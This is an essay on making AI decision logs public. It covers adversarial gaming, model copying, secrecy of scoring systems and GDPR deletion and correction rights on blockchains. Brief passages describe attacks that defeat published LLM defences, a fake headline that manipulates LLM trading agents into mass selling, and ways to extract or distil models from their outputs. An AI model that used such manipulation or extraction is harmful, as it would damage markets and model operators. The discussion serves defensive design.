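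The attacker needed huge numbers of practice games against a copy of KataGo, and a log of KataGo's past games couldn't have replaced them. But once the attacker had found the trap, a person could learn it from a record of the attacker's wins. Others could similarly learn from a public decision log how to exploit a weakness that only one attacker had the skill to find.

The record also helps defenders repair the failures they can see, but it doesn't guarantee that the repairs will last. KataGo's developers added examples of the trap to its training, and researchers tried two other defences: repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers, which won 78% to 91% of their games against the three defended versions, mostly with variations on the same trap. Language models have a similar problem. Milad Nasr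 and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks designed to defeat them, and most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, gave three recent language models a position in a stock and then a fake headline, and all three sold everything. In a simulated market with 400 such agents, one fake headline caused a crash every time. Automatic halts and strict loss limits outside the model prevented these crashes. If a fund's public log showed which news its agent had read before a sell-off, an attacker could write a similar story to trigger another, so the fund should have such limits in place before it publishes anything about what its agent reads.

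An attacker might not need the inputs. In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026), Wang and Saxena argue that outsiders could work out an agent's rules from public options trades if those rules are fixed and the agent does most of the trading in a particular contract. They didn't test this, but it is plausible, since a bot on the Base blockchain predicted purchases by wallets that traded in a regular loop.

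### Visitors to newly logged websites

Certificate Transparency provides the best measurements of how quickly attackers read a public log. Its entries helped outsiders catch Symantec, but they also reveal the names of new websites. To find out who was reading the entries, Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018), in *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications*, set up decoy sites (honeypots) with unguessable random names. They disclosed the names only by getting certificates, which added the names to the logs. Automated visitors began to arrive within minutes.

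By 2021, the first visits came within seconds of a site's certificate being logged. In *Certifiably Vulnerable*, Pletinckx, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) ran honeypots for 200 days alongside similar sites whose certificates were not logged. They used both older internet addresses and newer IPv6 ones, which are too numerous to search at random. On IPv6, the logged site received 2,700 packets of data and the unlogged site received none, which is strong evidence that the log attracted the visitors.

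Many visitors are harmless, such as search engines and security companies looking for fake bank websites. In *Uninvited Guests*, Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis tried to separate them from the attackers. Over ten weeks they created 4,657 certificates and received 1.5 million web requests from 31,898 addresses. Less than 2% of these addresses were also used by bots that search the internet without using the logs, so the bots that read the logs seem to be specialised.

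Kondracki and colleagues identified 105 malicious campaigns, which tried to steal data, find out what software the sites were running, or exploit known flaws. Some bots also tried to log in to the servers. Sites whose names suggested databases or administration pages received login attempts from more than twice as many IP addresses as sites named after famous brands. The attackers were therefore using the text of the log entries to choose targets.

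The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks online, describes similar visits to a new site almost immediately after it got its certificate. The visitors seemed to be looking for mistakes before the owner had finished setting up the site. A log of AI decisions could create the same problem by revealing that a company had just started using a new agent, especially if the entry listed the agent's tools. Delaying the first entries by a few days would give the company time to check its settings.

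A delay wouldn't protect old, neglected systems. Pletinckx and colleagues found that sites still using expired certificates tended to run older software with more known flaws. A model version that the bank should have replaced a year ago would also be easy to spot in a decision log.

### Copying a model from its answers

A competitor can copy a language model by collecting its answers and training another model to imitate them, a method called distillation. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained a model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The project cost less than $600, and Alpaca's answers to simple requests were often about as good as the OpenAI model's.

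Reasoning text seems to be especially valuable to imitators. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained an open model on just 1,000 questions, with answers and reasoning from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the result beat OpenAI's o1-preview, a leading reasoning model a few months earlier, on competition mathematics. The open model already had a lot of mathematical knowledge, so the examples mostly taught it how to use that knowledge. Even so, the result is a strong reason to leave an AI's stated reasoning out of a public log, as the Agent Flight Recorder does.

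In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models in order to copy their abilities. The companies could choose their questions, which makes the answers much more useful for copying than the decisions in a published log. A rival could learn how a bank lends from a log of its loan refusals, but not much else.

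Exact numbers reveal more about an AI system than text does, as in the loan example. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2024) recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using probabilities that OpenAI's service let customers obtain. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make this harder. A bank could similarly publish whether it approved each applicant but not their exact score.

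Copying an AI system can also help hold its operator accountable. LendingClub, an American online lender, published data on its loans for years, including the risk grades it gave them. Sarah Tan and colleagues (2018) trained an easily understood copy of its grading model and compared it with a second model trained on whether borrowers had repaid. Differences between the two can show where a lender judges people by something other than how likely they are to repay. The same data would have helped a competitor, and it's hard to see how a public log could allow one use and prevent the other.

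### What secrecy protects

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin described the underlying problem in a January 2024 essay on combining AI with blockchains. If an AI model makes decisions inside a public system and its workings are secret, users can't check it and have to trust whoever runs it. But if the model is open, attackers can "download and simulate it locally", perfect their attack in private, and then use it on the real system.

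Cryptographic commitments reduce the need for trust, but people can still test a secret model by submitting applications. Buterin therefore also considered limiting who can query a model and how often. Banks can enforce such limits more easily because they check customers' identities, whereas one person can open many accounts on a blockchain.

Governments also use the risk of gaming to justify secrecy. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined personal data from many public agencies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government refused to reveal the model or its risk indicators because people could adapt their behaviour to them. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The court accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud, but found that nobody could verify how the system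 worked, and that the law didn't require the state to tell people it had flagged them. It was also concerned about discrimination, because the government had used SyRI only in poorer neighbourhoods.

The judgment shows that the risk of people gaming a system isn't a sufficient reason for leaving citizens with no way to challenge it. The court didn't say that the government had to publish the whole model. Independent inspection and better notice to the people concerned might have met many of its objections.

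Secret rules can also be worse than outsiders suspect. In 2023 the news organisation Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *Wired* obtained a model that Rotterdam had used to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations. Its 315 inputs included people's gender, their fluency in Dutch and caseworkers' opinions of their appearance. Some of these are hard to game, and officials who had to publish them would probably have been too embarrassed to use them.

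Some gaming is also real improvement, as when a hotel cleans its rooms to rise in a ranking. Credit scores can work the same way. The company behind FICO, the most widely used American credit score, tells people that payment history counts for about 35% of their score and the amount they owe for about 30%. Lenders still rely on the score, largely because the easiest way for people to improve their payment history is to pay their bills.

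People faked FICO scores when it was easy. Some paid to be added to a stranger's old credit card so that the stranger's good record would appear in their own file. FICO first planned to ignore all shared cards, which would have hurt people who shared one with their spouse. In 2008 it said it had found a way to discount only the purchased ones. A decision-maker can make such repairs when it understands what people are faking.

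In 2023 Twitter, now X, published much of its recommendation code, along with the weights it gave to different reactions. A report counted against a post 738 times as much as a like counted for it. Critics quickly pointed out that groups could coordinate blocks and reports to bury someone's posts. People reading the code also found labels that tracked whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk, the company's owner. Twitter said the labels were only for statistics and removed them the same day.

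In January 2026 X released the code for a new system built around an AI model that predicts how likely each user is to like, share, block or report a post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. This time X left out the weights, citing security reasons in a note in the code. That concern is reasonable, because scammers who buy fake likes and replies could use the weights to choose the most effective ones. But the weights also determine whether X rewards posts that inform people or posts that make them angry, and outsiders can't check that without them. X could show the weights to an independent auditor and publish a cryptographic commitment to them.

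## Deletion rights and records that cannot be deleted

Suppose Ana pays off her debts and some years later wants the bank to delete its record of the refused loan. EU law often gives her that right. But if the record is on a public blockchain, the bank has no practical way to delete it, because thousands of computers it doesn't control hold copies.

### When a decision record is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person. Ana's entry is still covered after her name is removed if the bank or anyone else could work out who she is by means they are reasonably likely to use. The regulation covers the bank's opinion of her as well as the facts she supplied. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are personal data about the candidate, and "Debts too high for income" is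 a similar kind of comment.

The fund can't claim these rights, because the GDPR protects people, not companies. But the fund's log records which trader approved the daily limit, which is personal data about the trader. The fund could log only the trader's role and keep the name elsewhere.

Two general principles limit the bank's log even if nobody complains. Under data minimisation, the bank may use only the data it needs for its purpose. A log meant to prove that nobody has altered Ana's file needs only a hash of the file. Under storage limitation, the bank must delete or anonymise data it no longer needs.

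An organisation that copies personal data from a public source still has a duty to delete it. When a German court releases a bankrupt person from their remaining debts, a public register shows this for six months. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, copied the entries and kept them for three years. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency can't keep them for longer than the register does. If the register had been a public blockchain, anyone could still have looked up the entry years after the six-month limit.

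### What Article 17 gives Ana

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, Ana can have her data deleted if the bank no longer needs it, if she withdraws her consent and the bank has no other legal basis for using it, if she successfully objects to its use, or if the bank was using it unlawfully. The bank normally has a month to respond. If the bank has published data that it must delete, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others who use the data that she wants their links and copies removed.

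The bank can refuse a deletion request if EU or national law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data for a legal claim. Exceptions also exist for free expression, public health, public archives and research. If Ana asks for deletion the day after the bank turns her down, it can probably keep her file, because she might sue. But a reason to keep a file privately doesn't justify publishing it. If the bank had put her income on a public blockchain without a legal basis, she could demand deletion immediately.

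The law allows some public records to stay public for a long time. A company run by the Italian businessman Salvatore Manni became insolvent in 1992. Manni later had trouble selling holiday properties, blamed the public companies register, and asked the local chamber of commerce to remove his link to the old company. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice found no general right to have such links removed, since people may need to know who ran a company long after it closes. It let countries restrict access in exceptional cases. The court also pointed out that people choose to do business through a company, a choice that Ana did not make when she applied for a loan.

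China's Personal Information Protection Law also gives people a right to deletion, but a company may keep data that is technically hard to delete if it stops using it for anything except storage and security. This exception would help a blockchain operator, although anyone can still read data stored on a public chain.

California lets people ask businesses to delete data collected from them. Since August 2026, data brokers have also had to act on deletion requests that people send to all of them at once through a state website. But California's main privacy law exempts most of the data banks collect under federal financial privacy law, so it would do little for Ana. A federal rule also requires US lenders to keep loan applications for 25 months after telling the applicant the decision, so that regulators can check for discrimination.

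### The European guidelines on blockchains

The EDPB adopted the final version of its blockchain guidelines on 7 July 2026. They aren't law, but the national regulators who sit on the board enforce the GDPR, so a bank that ignores the guidelines is taking a risk.

The bank should first ask whether it needs a blockchain. It may use a public one only if public access is necessary for at least one purpose of the processing. Otherwise the EDPB prefers a permissioned blockchain, in which an authority decides who can read, write or create blocks, because this makes it clearer who is responsible for the data. If the bank has good reasons not to use a permissioned chain, the EDPB wants it to reconsider whether another technology would work.

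The bank also can't refuse deletion because it is technically impossible, since the GDPR required the bank to consider deletion when it chose the technology. The EDPB adds that if nobody designed a way to delete individual entries, compliance may require deleting the whole blockchain. The bank can't use the lifetime of the blockchain as its retention period unless it can show that it needs the data for that long.

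Asking for Ana's consent wouldn't solve the problem, because she could withdraw it and the bank would then have to delete or anonymise the data. The EDPB therefore says not to rely on consent when the design allows neither.

I think the log's purpose, accountability, makes public access necessary for the log's root and for statistics about refusals, but not for Ana's file. The EDPB interprets data minimisation as also requiring the minimum level of publicity, and the bank can let outsiders check for tampering without showing them her debts.

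The EDPB allows one narrow exception. If information needs to stay public for as long as the blockchain exists, it may be appropriate to publish it in a form that directly identifies people. The purpose must justify this, and a formal assessment must conclude that the operator has properly dealt with the risks to those people. The EDPB gives no example, but a companies register like the one in Manni's case might qualify.

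### What remains after the bank destroys the key

The bank could put Ana's entry on a blockchain in several forms and later destroy whatever it still controls. The table shows what would remain in each case.

| On the blockchain | What the bank destroys | What remains | The EDPB's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Nothing, since it controls only its own copy | Ana's whole entry | Strongly discouraged |
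| Encrypted text | The key | The whole entry, for anyone who kept the key or can break the encryption | Still personal data, and time will eventually defeat the encryption |
| Plain hash | The file | A value that anyone can test guesses against | Generally not enough protection |
| Salted or keyed hash | The file and the salt or key | A value that nobody can link to Ana, unless the secret leaked or the hash function fails | Personal data, but not linkable to the original after proper destruction |
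| Perfectly hiding commitment | The file and the random value | A value that fits every possible entry equally well | Useless for recovering or recognising the data |

Encrypting an entry protects it less than it seems to, because the blockchain keeps the whole encrypted text. Someone can copy that text today and decrypt it in thirty years if computers can break the encryption by then. A hash doesn't contain the entry, and a secret salt or key stops people from testing guesses against it.

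A perfectly hiding commitment removes the remaining doubt. The standard example, which Torben Pedersen published in 1991, is

c = g<sup>m</sup>h<sup>r</sup>

where m is a number that represents Ana's entry, r is a random number, and g and h are public values in a mathematical group of prime size q. There is a number x for which h = g<sup>x</sup>, but nobody should know it. The commitment therefore depends only on the remainder when m + xr is divided by q.

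An example with unrealistically small values, q = 11 and x = 3, shows why this hides the entry. If Ana's entry is m = 5 and the bank picks r = 2, then m + xr is 11, which leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by q. Using m = 8 and r = 1 also gives 11. Every possible m has exactly one r that leaves a remainder of 0, so once the bank has destroyed m and r, even unlimited computing power couldn't reveal which entry the bank had committed to.

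The salted SHA-256 commitment described earlier doesn't have this property. A computer that could try all 2<sup>128</sup> salts would find one that fits Ana's real entry and almost certainly none that fits a wrong guess. No such computer is foreseeable, so the difference matters mainly for records that might last a century.

Because the hiding is perfect, anyone who discovers x can open the commitment to a different entry. A powerful enough quantum computer could find x. The bank could then lie about what it had recorded, though Ana's privacy would still be safe.

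Destroying a key is also difficult because the bank has to find every backup and every copy it gave to an auditor, and it can't prove to Ana that it found them all. Ana's entries must also have a separate key, because destroying one that covers the whole log would make everyone else's entries impossible to check. In the Agent Flight Recorder, deleting an event's key has no effect while the operator can derive it again from the epoch key, so the operator would have to delete the encrypted file instead.

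The guidelines are not entirely consistent about keyed hashes. The EDPB recommends them, along with commitments, as a way to prove that data existed, but in its discussion of erasure it advises against putting personal data on a blockchain in hashed form. A perfectly hiding commitment is the safer choice for a bank.

### The industry's objections

The EDPB consulted the public on a draft in 2025, and some respondents said the draft would ban Bitcoin. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB replied that most of the critical comments misunderstood the GDPR or concerned matters outside its powers. The EDPB kept its preference for permissioned chains and changed little except the wording.

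*Misaligned Frameworks* (Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani, 2025) made a more careful case against the draft. It quotes Marina Markezic of the European Crypto Initiative, a lobby group, who compared deleting a blockchain to deleting the internet to enforce privacy. Tens of thousands of computers maintain the largest chains, and people's money exists only as entries on those chains. Aksoy and colleagues therefore want regulators to focus on the companies that put personal data on a chain.

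I agree with them about where responsibility should lie, but the guidelines mostly put it there already. A regulator can fine a bank that wrote Ana's income on Ethereum, but the fine wouldn't remove the record, because no regulator can make the whole world delete Ethereum. This is a good reason to be strict before anyone publishes the data.

Aksoy and colleagues also argue that data shouldn't count as personal if it exists only on a public blockchain and nobody has further information about the user. They point out that nobody has identified Bitcoin's inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, even though every Bitcoin transaction is public. But Nakamoto took great care to stay hidden and seems never to have spent most of the coins. Ana gave the bank her name and address, and most people who buy cryptocurrency through an exchange give the exchange theirs.

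### Coded data and the Single Resolution Board

In *EDPS v Single Resolution Board* (September 2025), the Court of Justice considered when coded data is personal. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which didn't have the list linking codes to names. The Board hadn't mentioned Deloitte in its privacy statement, and several people complained.

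The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, sided with them. According to Mondaq's *EDPS v SRB*, a lower court then partly annulled that decision, ruling that the EDPS should have asked whether Deloitte could realistically identify anyone.

The Court of Justice accepted that coded data isn't automatically personal for everyone who receives it. *Anonymisation After SRB*, by digidata, explains that the Court still overturned the lower court's judgment because an organisation's duty to tell people who will receive their data applies when it collects the data and depends on what it knows. The Board could identify the authors, so the Court didn't have to decide whether Deloitte could.

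This leaves a difficult question for public logs, because anyone can read them. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft open for comments until 30 October, the same dataset can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. The law firm E+H notes that publishing data may greatly widen the range of people whose ability to identify someone matters. A former bank employee who kept the key may be able to link a hash of Ana's file to her, even if a stranger could not.

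Another law firm, Slaughter and May, complains that the blockchain guidelines do not explain when, after this judgment, hashing or encryption makes data anonymous. This gap has a limited effect on deletion, because the hash should identify nobody once the bank has really destroyed both the file and the key. Until then, the hash is personal data at least for the bank, and the uncertainty is mostly about whether the operators of the computers that store it also have duties to Ana.

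In November 2025 the European Commission tried to settle the question by proposing to change the law so that information wouldn't be personal data for an organisation just because someone else could identify the person. National governments resisted, and in May 2026 a draft from the Council, which represents them, removed the change. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticises EU regulators for reading the GDPR so broadly that it became a "law of everything".

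White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council confirmed in October that it wanted to keep the existing definition, although it added a provision on coded data. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its position, so the existing definition still applies.

### How people get identified from coded entries

Suppose the bank publishes entries without names, and 600 of them are refusals in Ana's town in one year. A colleague knows that she asked for 12,000 euros in the first week of March. If applications are spread evenly over the year and one in twenty is for that amount, the colleague should expect about 0.6 other entries to match. If the entries also show applicants' ages to within a few years, and one in ten is close to Ana's, the expected number falls to about 0.06. There is a 94% chance that hers is the only match, and the colleague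 can read her income and debts.

People can also be singled out in real financial data after their names are removed. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues (2015) studied three months of credit card records for 1.1 million people and found that the shop and day of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of them.

Reusing a customer's code makes this worse. If the bank uses one code for all of Ana's entries, the colleague who finds the March refusal also finds her later applications, her overdraft and any missed payments. The EDPB therefore wants operators to prevent readers from linking a person's past and future entries. The simplest way is to give every entry a new random code and keep the list of codes off the blockchain.

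People can also link codes that were meant to look unrelated. Bitcoin users can have as many addresses as they like, but a payment that draws on several addresses usually shows that one person controls them all. Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues (2013) used this to group addresses, then made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops and other services to find out which groups those services controlled. A court could then ask an exchange for its customer's name.

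Old entries will become easier to link to people as re-identification methods improve and more data leaks. Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026) recommends reassessing anonymised data periodically because AI is improving these methods. This is sensible for a database, where entries can be deleted, but if the bank finds in 2035 that entries on a public blockchain have become identifiable, it can't delete them.

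### One deletion request, three designs

Suppose Ana asks for deletion six years after the refusal, when the bank no longer has any duty or reason to keep her file.

| Design | What the bank can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Full text on a public blockchain | Delete its own copy and ask others to do the same | Her income, debts and refusal, for anyone to read |
| Keyed hash on a blockchain, file in the bank's database | Destroy the file, the key and the backups | 32 bytes, the time of the entry and the bank's address on the chain |
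| Database that only supervisors can read | Delete the entry and tell the regulator to delete any copy it no longer needs | At most a note that the bank deleted something |

The request fails in the first design. Ana could complain to a regulator and perhaps win compensation, but anybody who searched for her entry would still find it.

It probably succeeds in the second, if the entry had its own key and nobody kept a copy. But if the bank recorded only one decision that afternoon, someone who knew when Ana had applied could still guess from its time that the entry was hers, though not what it contained. The bank could avoid this by anchoring one root for a whole day's decisions.

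Records are easiest to delete or hide when they are kept in the database. A bank could destroy evidence by deleting the files of people it had mistreated and claiming that they had requested the deletion. The regulator could guard against this by requiring the bank to keep each signed deletion request in a separate file with its own time limit.

Deletion can also hurt Ana, because the best evidence about her own case may be gone if she later learns that the bank discriminated against people in her neighbourhood. In the second design, she could ask for a copy of the file and the key before the bank destroys them. She could then prove what the bank had recorded, even after the bank could no longer look it up.

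### Blockchains that allow deletion

Spain's data protection authority built a proof of concept to show that a blockchain can support the right to erasure. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) cites it as evidence that deletion is possible with suitable design and governance. The people who run the blockchain's computers have to agree in advance on who can order a deletion, and each must then remove the data from their own copy. Ten banks with a contract could do this, but on a public blockchain anyone who disagreed could keep the old copy.

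Another approach is to make the blockchain editable. Giuseppe Ateniese and colleagues (2017) proposed linking blocks with a chameleon hash, which lets someone with a secret key change the input without changing the result. Pedersen's formula also allows this if someone knows x, which acts as the key. In the small example above, that person can replace the entry 5 with the entry 8 by changing r from 2 to 1. The result stays the same, so all the later blocks still link correctly.

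The simple formula has a serious flaw, because anyone who saw both versions can work out the secret. The entry rose by 3 while r fell by 1, so the secret x must be 3 / 1 = 3. Ateniese and colleagues used a stronger kind of chameleon hash to avoid this. But whoever holds the key can still rewrite the log without breaking the chain, and a tamper-evident log is supposed to prevent that. Splitting the key between several parties, as suggested earlier for opening records, would make false edits harder.

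Dominic Deuber, Bernardo Magri and Sri Aravinda Krishnan Thyagarajan (2019) designed a version for public blockchains that needs no secret key. Anyone can propose an edit, and the people who produce blocks vote on it. The chain keeps a hash of the old block so everyone can see that an approved edit took place. This design is much better for accountability, but Ana would have to ask strangers to vote on her privacy. Her request would also draw attention to the entry and encourage people to save it before it could be removed.

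Aksoy and colleagues mention that Ethereum's users changed their ledger once, after a thief exploited a flaw in an investment fund called The DAO in 2016. This is a weak precedent for deletion because the change moved the stolen money but left the old transactions readable, and people who objected kept the original version running as Ethereum Classic.

### Deletion markers

An operator that keeps its own log can replace a deleted entry with a marker. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes this in a draft format for hash-chained logs of what AI agents do. The draft was submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body.

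When someone exercises their right to erasure, the operator destroys the record's contents and puts a "tombstone" in its place within 30 days. The tombstone contains the original record's number, time, hash and link to the previous record, along with when and why the operator deleted the contents. Without the hash, the next record's link would no longer match and the log would look as if someone had tampered with it.

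Replacing a record with a tombstone doesn't always remove all personal data, although the March version claims it does. The tombstone keeps an unsalted hash, so someone who can guess the rest of the record can check the guess against it. If the operator signed the original, the tombstone also keeps the signature, which allows the same test with the operator's public key.

The August version of the draft makes this problem worse. Sharif added an optional fingerprint of a record's full content and recommends keeping it in the tombstone, so that people can later verify that specific content existed. Anyone with access to the log could test guesses about Ana's income against that fingerprint. Adding a salt to each record and destroying the salt with the contents would fix most of the problem.

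A second weakness of tombstones is that the chain doesn't protect the stated reason for deletion, because the next record's link covers the original record and not the tombstone. An operator could delete an embarrassing record in June, say that a customer requested it, and change the date or the reason in July. To prevent this, the operator could also add each deletion to the end of the log as a new entry, which later records would protect.

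### When a court forbids deletion

A record can outlast a deletion request even if it isn't on a blockchain. In 2023 *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and other publishers later brought similar cases. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and worried that people who used it to get around paywalls would delete their conversations afterwards.

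On 13 May 2025, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but it now had to keep them for users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and for most software developers who used its models. The order didn't cover Enterprise and Edu customers.

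OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users, but a district judge upheld it in June. The court rejected a ChatGPT user's request to join the case to protect people's privacy. OpenAI said it would store the data separately and let only a small legal and security team see it.

OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, when the two sides agreed to lift it. OpenAI still had to keep the conversations it had already saved. The court later ordered it to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026. Those conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, so the publishers' main evidence was older than the order that had stopped users' deletions.

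The GDPR might not have prevented such an order. Its exception for legal obligations covers only EU and member-state law, so a US court order doesn't qualify by itself, but OpenAI could cite the exception for legal claims. That exception probably doesn't justify keeping the chats of hundreds of millions of people for one lawsuit, since very few of those chats had anything to do with newspaper articles.

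A bank could face a similar order if its customers sued it for discrimination. It might then have to keep Ana's file after promising to delete it, and she might want it kept if she was one of the people suing. The order against OpenAI did not affect business customers with "zero data retention" agreements, because OpenAI had never stored their conversations.

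## Errors that permanent records keep and errors in reading them

Ana may care more about correcting her record than deleting it. Suppose again that the bank misread her income as 2,100 euros and refused the loan. Her entry falsely states that she earns 2,100 euros, but it correctly records that the bank refused her, even though the refusal was a bad decision.

A log can also mislead people even when every entry is correct. If a broker submits the same hopeless application 30 times, the log correctly shows 30 refusals. A journalist who mistakes these for 30 different applicants will wrongly accuse the bank of turning down 30 people.

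### Why auditors want to keep mistakes

An auditor wants to keep the mistaken refusal because it is evidence about the bank. If the bank deleted every mistaken refusal after fixing it, a system that had misread thousands of incomes would seem to have made no mistakes. Ana may want the entry gone, because another lender that sees the word "refused" might not read further.

Guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) mostly supports the auditor. Organisations may keep records of mistakes if they clearly mark them as mistakes. A hospital can keep a wrong diagnosis on file because it explains the treatment the patient received. An employer can keep the record of a dismissal that a tribunal later found unfair, but the record must show the tribunal's decision. Such records can also help the person concerned. If Ana had to take a more expensive loan elsewhere, she can use the entry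 to prove why.

The bank can't defend the wrong figure as part of its opinion of Ana. The ICO says a credit score is a statistical result, not an opinion, so the lender must make sure the data behind it are accurate.

Some false entries do harm however clearly they are labelled. The UK now lets people have certain records of malicious allegations erased if the accuser has been convicted of a specified offence or is under a stalking protection order. According to the data protection blog Information Rights and Wrongs, the MP Stella Creasy proposed the change partly because she had struggled to get records of a false allegation removed.

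The conflict over Ana's mistaken refusal is easier to resolve when access to the log can be restricted, so that a supervisor can read the refusal but other lenders cannot. If the log is fully public, both can read it.

### Correcting an entry with a later one

The bank can't change entry 3 in an append-only log, but it can add entry 9 to record that the income in entry 3 was wrong and that it has withdrawn the refusal. The EDPB accepts that a later entry can sometimes satisfy the right to rectification, even though the original stays visible. In other cases rectification requires erasure, and the bank has to handle it like a deletion request, for example by destroying the file whose hash is in the log.

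The guidelines don't include a way to tell these cases apart. A sensible test would be whether the old entry could still harm Ana after a reader has seen the correction. A refusal marked as the bank's mistake probably wouldn't harm her, but an entry that wrongly called her a fraudster still could.

The EDPB wants organisations to take the "utmost care" over accuracy before they write anything to a blockchain, because so little can be done afterwards. It also worries about entries that were once right but have gone out of date. The record of Ana's debts may be correct on the day of the refusal, but someone who reads it ten years later could take them for her current debts.

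Ana can also contest the refusal itself. The log can prove that the bank refused her, but the bank can't use it to argue that the refusal is final. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to human intervention in significant decisions that software makes alone. The EDPB says this right applies to smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, even after the program has carried out the decision and "regardless of what is registered on the blockchain".

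A correction made in a later entry is easy to miss. The inclusion proof for entry 3 still works after the bank adds entry 9, and it doesn't reveal the correction. Someone with an old copy of entry 3 could show it to another lender, who would have to search all the later entries to find out that it was wrong. Certificate Transparency has the same gap, since its logs record that an authority issued a certificate but not whether the authority later cancelled it.

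The bank could close the gap by adding a second Merkle tree that holds the current status of each entry and anchoring the roots of both trees. Lenders would then ignore any entry without a recent proof of its status.

Data protection law also generally requires organisations to pass corrections on. LMC's *Amending medical records*, which advises family doctors in the UK, says a practice must tell everyone it gave the wrong data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A bank with a public log has no list of the log's readers, so it cannot notify each of them.

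### Whether corrections reach readers

Scientific journals have long been expected to keep a retracted paper available and label it as retracted, but most people who cite it afterwards don't mention the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, found 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722 of them (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

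People are more likely to notice a correction when the error is famous, but hardly anyone will hear about the correction to Ana's income. The retraction of Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent paper linking a vaccine to autism is probably the best known in medicine. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* found that 71.7% of the works citing the paper between 2011 and 2018 noted the retraction.

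Part of the problem is missing labels. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* checked 120 retracted papers and found that only 98 had a clear retraction label on at least one public copy. Even a prominent label may not be enough. In *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology*, papers with the word "retraction" in their titles had a median of one later citation, the same as papers without it.

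Automatic warnings seem to work better. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, found that 71.6% of 1,181 citations of retracted papers needed fixing. These citations stayed uncorrected for a median of 3.68 years, but editors fixed them sooner when a bot had flagged the paper. The flags may not fully explain the difference, since the study didn't assign them at random.

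Software that reads records misses corrections too. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked for 2,082 officially corrected errors in a public collection of EU law used to train language models and found that 95.5% were still there. Gracia then showed five models the wrong and corrected versions of 59 passages. The models picked the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than guessing. When each version carried its date and a label saying whether it was the original or the correction, the four larger models picked the corrected version 99% to 100% of the time.

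That is a strong argument for delivering a correction with the entry it corrects. But the test was easy because the label practically gave the answer. It also didn't show what effect labels in the training data would have.

For records about individuals, getting the correction made is often the harder step. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found in 2012 that one in five consumers had an error that a credit agency corrected after they disputed it, and that about 5% had errors that could make loans or insurance more expensive. It later followed up with 121 people who had unresolved disputes. Of these, 84 still believed their reports were wrong, and half of the 84 planned to give up. Successful corrections mostly lasted, and deleted information reappeared for only about 1% of people.

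Enforcement seems to matter a great deal to how credit agencies handle complaints. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) passes complaints to the three big agencies. Its *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) counted more than 4.6 million in 18 months. About 52% concerned errors or poor investigations that people said they had already tried to resolve. The news organisation ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025, when the Trump administration was cutting back the CFPB. Equifax, which had just agreed to a legally binding settlement over its handling of disputes, showed no similar fall. The agencies say that many complaints are illegitimate, but that wouldn't easily explain why Experian and Equifax diverged.

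Robert Stewart and Sarah Lageson compared the official criminal records of 101 people with commercial background checks. Maryland Today's *Study Shows Background Checks Don't Always Check Out* reports that more than half of the people had at least one charge on a check that didn't match their official record. Other checks listed a charge but left out the later entry showing how the case ended, so an employer couldn't tell whether a court had dismissed it.

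### What it took to reverse the DAO theft

Ana would need strangers' help to change what users of a public blockchain accept as true. Ethereum's users made such a change after the theft from The DAO in 2016. The fund's program paid out money before it updated the balance, so the thief could withdraw the same money repeatedly. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) puts the loss at about $60 million, when all the ether in existence was worth about $1.5 billion. According to BitMEX's *Revisiting "The DAO"*, the thief took about 3.6 million ether, and rescuers used the same flaw to move another 8.1 million out of the thief's reach.

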